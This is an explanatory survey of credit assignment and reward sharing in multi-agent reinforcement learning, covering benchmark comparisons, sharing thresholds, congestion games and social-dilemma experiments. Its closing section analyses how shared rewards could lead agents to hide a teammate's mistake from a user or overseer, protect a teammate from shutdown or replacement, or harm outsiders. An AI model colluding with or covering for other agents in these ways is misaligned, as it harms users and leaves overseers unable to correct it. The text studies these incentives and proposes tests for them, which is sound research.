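VDN overtook IPPO once there were three players, as expected from the noise argument. But MAPPO, which doesn't divide credit, did better still in the larger teams. Its critic was given the player's own cards during training, whereas VDN used only the player's view. In this game, the extra information for the critic seems to have helped more than dividing the reward.

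Yu and colleagues also found a large gap in six football scenarios, where MAPPO scored in 66–95% of attempts and QMIX in 3–16%. Dividing credit is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CDS, which also uses value decomposition but adds a reward for exploring, scored in 58–94% of attempts in five of the six scenarios.

### COSAC's comparisons

Most benchmarks change the learner, the critic and the use of old data along with the credit method. *COSAC* keeps more of these fixed. It compares its counterfactual credit with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same signal from the team reward, and with C3, which estimates credit by changing an action and rerunning the later agents.

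In the simplest experiment, agents took turns choosing one of four actions. Every method had the same number of reward evaluations, and each setting had 300 runs. The table shows *regret*, which measures how far the team fell short of the best reward during training, so lower is better.

| Credit method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 6 agents | 8 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal for all (MA-GRPO) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
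| Counterfactual credit (COSAC) | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
| Credit from reruns (C3) | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.273 |

Counterfactual credit was slightly worse than the plain signal with two agents and 18% better with ten. This is good evidence that the benefit of dividing credit can grow with the team. Still, the plain signal's regret rose by only 8% between those team sizes. C3 did worst throughout because its reruns used much of the budget, which left it with fewer updates.

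Dividing credit incorrectly can work worse than a plain team reward. In one two-agent game, the reward depended only on whether the agents' action numbers had the same parity (both even or both odd). COSAC normally assumes that each agent adds a separate amount to the reward, which is false in this game. Its regret was 0.144, compared with 0.104 for the plain team reward. When its reward model could include pairs of actions, its regret fell to 0.084.

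#### Science questions

The paper then trained teams of four small language models, each with its own adjustable weights. The agents answered a multiple-choice science question in turn, and each saw the earlier answers. The team reward blended two scores:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{ind}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{cons}}$$

The independent score $r_{\text{ind}}$ is the fraction of agents that answered correctly. The consensus score $r_{\text{cons}}$ is the fraction that gave the most common answer, but it is zero if that answer is wrong. If three of four agents are right, both scores are 0.75. If one is right and the other three give the same wrong answer, the independent score is 0.25 and the consensus score is 0.

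Unlike in OpenAI Five's blend, every agent here receives the same reward at every $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ changes what counts as success for the team, but not how reward is shared between agents.

| Team reward | Average during training, same signal | Average during training, COSAC | Final, same signal | Final, COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
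| Equal blend ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Independent only ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had the higher average reward during training in all three cases, by 0.02 to 0.06. Its final reward was higher in two cases and lower in the third, but the standard errors of the final rewards are 0.03 to 0.05, so those differences could easily be chance.

The experiment used only ten questions, with one run each. The researchers chose questions on which the agents initially disagreed and had room to improve, and trained a separate team repeatedly on each one. The scores therefore measure how quickly a team learned the answer to a question it kept seeing, and are weak evidence of how it would do on new questions.

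The size of COSAC's lead across the three rewards is also puzzling, because it was smallest with the independent score. That score is exactly a sum of separate contributions, as COSAC's reward model assumes, so it should have favoured COSAC most. The paper takes the results to mean that credit for each agent helps most when success depends on agreement, but ten questions are too few to be confident of that.

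#### Programming tasks

In a further experiment, four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short programs for ten tasks, with three runs per task. The average reward during training was 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with the plain signal, a borderline difference (p = 0.051). One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the gain. COSAC scored higher than the plain signal on four tasks, the same on two and lower on four.

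The researchers also gave COSAC four times the learning rate to compensate for its smaller credit values. This is reasonable, but it means the methods differed in more than credit. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. COSAC's advantage was mostly in learning speed. In a simulated assembly task with five robots, it also learned faster than the plain team reward, but the two approached similar final rewards. We would expect this if dividing credit serves to reduce noise, because an agent trained on the team reward can reach the same behaviour with more samples. The ranking of two methods can then depend on when researchers stop training. On one hard StarCraft map, MAPPO won 52% of battles after a shorter training run and 91% after the full run.

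Batch size matters for the same reason. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO performed poorly below a certain batch size, which varied by task, and that much larger batches could waste samples. They also got better results when each update used all the data at once instead of splitting it into smaller batches. COSAC's comparisons used only 8 to 32 attempts per update, and noise in a shared reward should do the most harm when batches are that small. Avalon-M1, which learned from an undivided reward, used far larger batches.

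Shared weights may explain more. The earlier calculation showed that using one network limits noise even in large teams, provided the agents face the same kind of choice. The agents in the PPO experiments on StarCraft shared weights, which helps a plain team reward. COSAC's language models did not, so each had to learn from its own noisy signal. Papoudakis and colleagues ran all nine of their methods with and without shared weights. On average, sharing raised scores everywhere except in the matrix games, although the averages were too close to rule out chance. Those averages combine methods that divide credit with methods that don't, so they don't show whether sharing helps a plain team reward more.

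A method for dividing credit can also fail because its estimates are poor, even if accurate credit would help. COMA's theory assumes a good critic, and its repeated failures suggest that it often doesn't have one. Simpler estimates can do better. Dr.Reinforce, which learns to predict immediate rewards, beat plain REINFORCE on its grid tasks, and COSAC fits a simple regression to a single step of play.

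Sparse rewards make good estimates harder to get. In Papoudakis and colleagues' simulated warehouse, robots earn a reward only after delivering a requested shelf. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 49, MAA2C and IPPO about 32, and COMA, VDN and QMIX about 1 or less. Papoudakis and colleagues concluded that value decomposition needs more frequent rewards. But IQL, which doesn't divide credit, also scored below 1, and all the Q-learning methods were trained on a tenth as much data as the others. Papadopoulos and colleagues later found that QPLEX could learn in several tasks with sparse rewards, which contradicts the general claim.

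### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative experiment would use the same learner and vary only the credit method and the number of agents. It would compare the plain team reward with credit from a learned critic and with exact credit computed in a simulator. Each condition would get the same tuning effort and total computation, including any used to train critics or rerun episodes. The tasks would have to stay equally difficult as the team grows, and some should take many steps.

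If exact credit helps more as agents are added but learned credit does not, then noise from teammates is a real problem and the remaining work is to build better critics. If a plain team reward eventually reaches the same score, dividing credit saves samples but does not lead to better behaviour. Repeating the comparison with and without shared weights, and with small and large batches, would show when that saving justifies the extra effort of dividing credit.

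COSAC's experiment with two to ten agents is closest to this design, but each agent acts only once per episode. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator runs long episodes and can replay them to measure credit, but its team is fixed at eight agents.

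## How large a share of teammates' reward changes behaviour

Methods that divide credit are meant to help agents learn the same behaviour with fewer samples. Changing how much of its teammates' reward an agent is trained on can change which behaviour training favours. It often doesn't, because the agent chooses among a limited number of actions, and a larger share matters only if it changes which action has the highest expected reward.

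### The threshold in the running example

Suppose two agents play the game of gathering and helping, and the designer blends their rewards with team spirit τ. Agent 2 gathers. If agent 1 gathers too, both earn 3, so its blended reward is 3 at any τ. If agent 1 helps, it earns 1 and the average is 4.5, so it gets

$$(1-\tau)\times 1 + \tau \times 4.5 = 1 + 3.5\tau$$

This exceeds 3 only when τ is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If agent 2 helps instead, agent 1 gets 8 − 3.5τ for gathering and 2 for helping, so gathering is better at every τ.

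| τ | Gathering beside a gatherer | Helping a gatherer | Stable outcome | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | both gather | 6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.05 | both gather | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.75 | both gather | 6 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3.1 | one gathers, one helps | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | one gathers, one helps | 9 |

Raising τ from 0 to 0.5 doesn't change the outcome, though the agents take longer to learn to gather because the advantage of gathering shrinks from 2 to 0.25. Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the team's reward by half. An experimenter who compared only two of these values could therefore conclude that sharing has no effect on behaviour or a huge one, depending on which two they chose.

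The jump depends on the agents being able to take different roles. If both follow the same policy and help with probability $q$, gathering beats helping by $2 - 3.5\tau + 4q$. Above the threshold, they settle where this gap is zero, at $q = (3.5\tau - 2)/4$. They help 20% of the time at τ = 0.8 and 37.5% of the time at τ = 1. The team's average reward rises gradually, from 6 at the threshold to 7.125 at τ = 1.

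The same reasoning gives a threshold for any team. If an action costs an agent $c$ and its $n-1$ teammates gain $b$ between them, the agent does better by taking it when

$$\tau > \frac{nc}{nc + b - c}$$

With a cost of 2 and a gain of 5 to one teammate, the threshold is 0.57 in a team of two, 0.77 in a team of five and 0.985 in a team of 100. It rises because the average gives each teammate less weight in larger teams. If every teammate gains 5, the threshold falls towards 2/7 as the team grows. Whether a team spirit of 0.8 is high or low therefore depends on what agents can do for one another.

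### The selfishness level

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) turns this kind of threshold into a general measure. It adds α times the group's total reward to each player's own reward, and defines a game's *selfishness level* as the smallest α at which at least one of the group's best outcomes is also an equilibrium.

To find the selfishness level, they take each player who could gain by leaving that outcome and divide the player's gain by the group's loss, a ratio they call the *appeal factor*. In the running example, an agent that stops helping gains 2 and the team loses 3, so the appeal factor is 2/3. The other agent can't gain by changing its action, so the selfishness level is also 2/3.

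Apt and Schäfer also show how to convert between the formulas researchers use for sharing reward. The table applies their conversions to the running example.

| Agent's objective | Threshold |
|---|---|
| own reward + α × total | α = 2/3 |
| (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × average | τ = 4/7 |
| (1 − γ) × own reward + γ × total | γ = 2/5 |
| (1 − δ) × own reward + δ × the other agent's reward | δ = 2/7 |

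All four rows describe the same incentive. A paper that reports a threshold of 0.3 and another that reports 0.6 may therefore agree.

In their public goods game, players pay into a fund, which a central authority multiplies and divides equally among everyone. If the authority doubles the fund, the selfishness level is 0.5 with four players and 0.98 with 100. These correspond to team spirit values of 0.67 and 0.99. Each contribution adds the same amount to the group's total whatever the group's size, but the contributor gets back less of it in a larger group.

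Some games have an infinite selfishness level, including the paper's versions of the tragedy of the commons and of competition between firms that choose how much to produce. In these games, only a full team reward makes the best outcome an equilibrium, because players can adjust their actions by tiny amounts. Suppose two fishing fleets catch $x_1$ and $x_2$, and fleet $i$ earns $x_i(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The best total catch is 0.5. At that point, a fleet that catches slightly more gains in proportion to the extra catch, while the group loses only in proportion to the square of the extra catch. Any self-interest left in the objective therefore makes the extra catch worthwhile. The total catch in equilibrium is 0.67 at τ = 0, 0.6 at τ = 0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 1, so every increase in sharing changes how much the fleets catch.

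### The smallest transfer that makes cooperation dominant

The selfishness level requires only that a good outcome be stable once the agents have reached it. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis and colleagues (2023) set the stricter requirement that cooperating be each player's best choice whatever the others do. They then ask how much of its own reward each player can keep if that requirement is to hold.

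In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can either get 1 by defecting or give the other player 3 by cooperating. Cooperation becomes dominant when each player keeps less than three quarters of its own reward and the rest goes to the other player, which corresponds to a team spirit above one half.

With more players, how much of its own reward each can keep depends on who affects whom. In the circular version, where each player can help only the next one round, equal sharing among all $n$ players gives them an incentive to cooperate only if each keeps at most $3/(n+2)$ of its reward, which is 60% with three players and about 3% with 100. If each player shares only with the one whose help it needs, it can keep up to 75% in a circle of any size. A designer who knows who affects whom can therefore create the incentive to cooperate by having each player share with far fewer teammates, which also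 keeps irrelevant teammates' rewards out of the learning signal.

In the running example, no equal share can make the team's best outcome dominant, because that outcome requires two agents in identical positions to act differently. Willis and colleagues discuss a similar three-player game in which the group does best when two players cooperate and the third defects. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes stable, but it can't determine which player defects because it treats them all alike. Unequal sharing can determine this if the players choose the outcome in advance.

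Training the two agents on different shares of the team's reward also works in the game of gathering and helping. Suppose the designer trains agent 1 on its own reward alone and agent 2 on the average of both rewards. Agent 1 always does better by gathering. Agent 2 then gets 4.5 for helping and 3 for gathering, so it helps. The team earns 9, and the agents don't have to learn by trial and error which of them should help.

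### When more sharing makes the outcome worse

So far, extra sharing of reward has either helped or made no difference, but it can do harm in congestion games, where players choose routes and each road slows down as more of them use it.

Two drivers each have a direct route and a detour. Driver 1's direct route crosses the north bridge and its detour crosses the south bridge. For driver 2 it is the other way round. Crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes if both do, and a detour adds 15 minutes.

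| Routes | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the detour | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Only driver 1 goes direct | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Both go direct | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose both drivers start on the detour. A selfish driver 1 switches to the direct route, which saves him 5 minutes but delays driver 2 by 10. Driver 2 then switches too, and both arrive in 10 minutes. If each driver minimises total travel time instead, neither switches, because the first switch would raise the total from 50 minutes to 55. With blended objectives, both drivers end up on the direct route when τ is below 2/3 and stay on the detour when it is above. Staying on the detour resembles the trap in the climbing game, where a team reward discourages the first step of a two-step change.

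Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give a general bound, which they credit to Caragiannis and colleagues. It concerns the *price of anarchy*, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. If delays rise linearly with traffic and every player gives weight α to the total cost and 1 − α to its own, the price of anarchy can be as high as

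$$\frac{5 + 4\alpha}{2 + \alpha}$$

This ratio is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for fully altruistic ones. In the example of the two drivers, it is 3 if the detour adds 20 minutes instead of 15, because their journeys then take 60 minutes in total when they could take 20.

Chen and colleagues explain this by pointing out that one player's move can hurt many others. Altruistic players take that harm into account, so they are content to stay in more situations, and these extra equilibria include both bad and good ones. The cost of the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as altruism increases. Sharing thus improves the best case but worsens the worst case, and we can't tell from the bounds which equilibrium learning agents will reach.

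The harm also depends on the kind of game. When each player chooses one road from the same set of parallel roads, the worst-case ratio falls from 4/3 to 1 as players become more altruistic. Altruism also lowers the ratio when there are so many players that no single one noticeably affects traffic, and all are equally altruistic.

In mixed populations, altruistic agents can make outcomes worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers traffic in which some cars are completely altruistic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and the rest are completely selfish. For the class of road networks he studies, the worst possible harm from the altruists is greatest when they make up half the traffic, and it vanishes as their share approaches none or all. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel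 Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that rule out such harm. Agents that do well together under a team reward may therefore do damage when they share roads or networks with agents that have a different objective.

### Experiments that varied the share

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) looked for thresholds in games too complex to solve on paper. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, and a patch never regrows once they have picked its last apple. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and cleaning the river earns no reward.

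The researchers first trained agents without sharing rewards, adding players one at a time. With five or more players in Commons Harvest, the agents stripped the patches and everyone's reward collapsed. The researchers then gradually lowered the proportion of its own reward that each agent kept, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. Every agent had its own network. The table gives the group's total reward over five runs, with standard deviations, and converts the proportion kept into team spirit.

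| Proportion kept | Equivalent τ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.78 | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.82 | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.91 | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |

In Commons Harvest, the effect of sharing reward has something close to a threshold. Total reward nearly doubled between one level of sharing and the next, and the large differences between runs mostly disappeared. Sharing more than that didn't raise the total any further.

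The change in Clean Up was more gradual. Willis and colleagues used a significance cut-off of 0.1, and the result at 0.29 was worse than the best result (p = 0.06), so they put the threshold between 0.25 and 0.29. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, they would have put the threshold one step higher.

Recordings of one Clean Up run show that, before reward sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples once they appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of the others' harvest, much as the helper's does in the running example.

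Because the researchers increased sharing in sequence, agents at the later steps had also trained for longer. A second set of runs partly addresses this problem by starting from agents that had learned the game alone and keeping the share fixed throughout each run. Agents again failed to cooperate without sharing. Performance was best at the estimated threshold, and better than with a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent gets clearer feedback when it keeps more of its own reward. OpenAI started training at a low team spirit for the same reason.

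In these runs, agents that kept slightly more than the threshold also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. Agents that had already learned to be selfish did worse with that amount of sharing. The objective was the same in both cases, so the share needed to change behaviour depends partly on what agents have already learned.

Sharing did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, and performance fell slightly as it increased. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater; green ones, worth 2 split among everyone; blue ones, worth 3 split among everyone except the eater; and orange ones, which destroy red ones. Even a selfish agent does better with green, although it gets only 0.4 from each one, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow and the agent later profits when its teammates eat those. The agents therefore already had a reason to cooperate,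 but those that started with all five players present ate red almost exclusively because the benefit of green arrived too late for them to connect it with the cause.

The newer benchmark *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) allows this kind of comparison on a larger scale. It has 20 environments that mix cooperation and competition, and in each a user can switch the agents' training reward between private, integrated and cooperative without changing the payoffs. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under every setting with seven random seeds. Three settings are too few to locate a threshold, but the design can show whether an effect of sharing reward holds across algorithms. Pant and Yu also describe numerical failures in training that depended on the reward setting, so a drop in score after a change of reward may mean that training failed, even if the incentives improved.

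### Changing who is on the team

A designer can also share reward equally within each team and vary the team's size. One experiment did this with 30 agents that met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Each agent learned from its team's average reward and could see which team its partner belonged to.

Agents without teammates learned to defect. With a single teammate, they learned to cooperate with everyone, even though they met that teammate in only 3% of encounters. When all 30 agents were on one team, they acted roughly at random and earned a reward of about 2 each, half of what full cooperation would have brought.

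The objective alone would predict the opposite results. For a pair, cooperating with an outsider lowers the pair's total reward by 1 and brings no immediate gain. In a team of 30, every act of cooperation raises the team's total by 4. But that gain is hard to detect among the results of 29 other agents, so agents in the team of 30 failed to learn to cooperate even though they had the best reason to.

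A moderate team size also worked best in the same researchers' version of Clean Up, where all the agents belonged to one team. In a team of four, two agents picked apples and the other two cleaned different parts of the river. Team reward was lower in a team of six, which had three cleaners, two of them working on the same part. Adding agents also made the map more crowded, so noise in the shared reward may not be the only cause of the drop.

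Whether a team benefits from such a division of labour depends on how the team reward combines the agents' efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) work this out for teams that divide effort between tasks in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the highest effort either agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. Two agents that specialise in different tasks get a reward of 1, while two that both split their effort evenly get ½. If each task's score is instead the average effort put into it, specialising has no advantage when agents can divide their effort freely. Giving every agent the full team reward therefore doesn't by itself favour different roles.

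### Helping, covering up and outsiders

The boundary matters for safety because agents can do things for one another that the designer doesn't want. A narrow boundary removes the direct incentive to make sacrifices for a teammate or cover up its mistakes, but it also removes the direct incentive to help.

Suppose an agent can hide a teammate's mistake from a user. The effort lowers the agent's own reward by 2, and hiding the mistake spares the teammate a loss of 5 but causes the user a loss of 20. The user's loss isn't in either agent's reward, so the agent faces the same trade-off as when it helps a gatherer, and the threshold is again 4/7. No value of τ encourages helping the gatherer while discouraging hiding the mistake. To do both, the designer would have to put the user's loss into the reward. A weight of 0.08 on that loss would be enough here at any τ, because hiding the mistake never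 raises the agent's blended reward by more than 1.5.

Decent evidence shows that sharing rewards affects whether agents help each other. The full-time cleaner appeared only after agents shared rewards, and the language models that Jha and colleagues trained on individual rewards often withheld useful numbers. Evidence on cover-ups is missing, because these experiments measured apples, solved problems and cooperation between players, and none gave agents the chance to hide a teammate's fault from an overseer. The prediction that a narrow boundary would prevent cover-ups rests only on the agents' incentives.

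The mushroom game also shows a limit to that prediction. An agent that received no share of its teammates' rewards still gained by changing what they did later. By the same logic, an agent that depends on a teammate's work may have a selfish reason to protect that teammate from being shut down or replaced.

A wide boundary has a different weakness, because it still leaves out everyone outside the team. Outsiders' rewards have zero weight at every τ, while teammates' rewards gain weight as τ rises. Suppose an action lowers an agent's own reward by 0.5, raises each of its four teammates' rewards by 1 and lowers an outsider's by 10. An agent trained on individual reward avoids the action, but an agent with τ above 0.42 does better by taking it, so more sharing has given it a reason to harm the outsider.

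Game theory offers some support for this concern. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) describes earlier work on congestion games in which players form coalitions whose members minimise their joint cost and ignore everyone else's. Such coalitions can lead to equilibria with a higher total cost than if every player had acted alone. Among trained agents, the closest evidence is the decline in reports to humans during Avalon-M1's training, but there was no comparison with training on individual reward.

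In the prisoner's dilemma with 30 agents, by contrast, agents with one teammate also cooperated with outsiders. There are at least two possible explanations. The agents may have learned to cooperate with everyone because cooperating with their teammate raised their reward. Or they may have had an indirect incentive, because outsiders could see an agent's team and learn to treat that team's members well or badly.

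This distinction between incentives and habits matters whenever a designer uses the boundary as a safeguard. The reward shapes an agent only during training. Afterwards, the agent may keep habits it learned in an earlier stage with a different boundary, or in tasks where cooperation happened to raise its reward. Setting the weight on teammates' reward to zero in the last stage of training would remove the direct incentive to cover for them, but it might not remove the habit, especially if that stage has no situations where the habit lowers the agent's reward.

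A designer could test for this by offering trained agents the same trade twice, once where a teammate benefits and once where an outsider does. If the agents make the sacrifice only for teammates, their behaviour matches the boundary. If they make it for both, it is more likely that they have a general habit of helping or expect help in return. Testing them in one-off encounters with anonymous partners would remove any prospect of help in return. The designer could then continue training with a narrower boundary, on tasks where the sacrifice lowers the agent's own reward, and measure how long the behaviour lasts.
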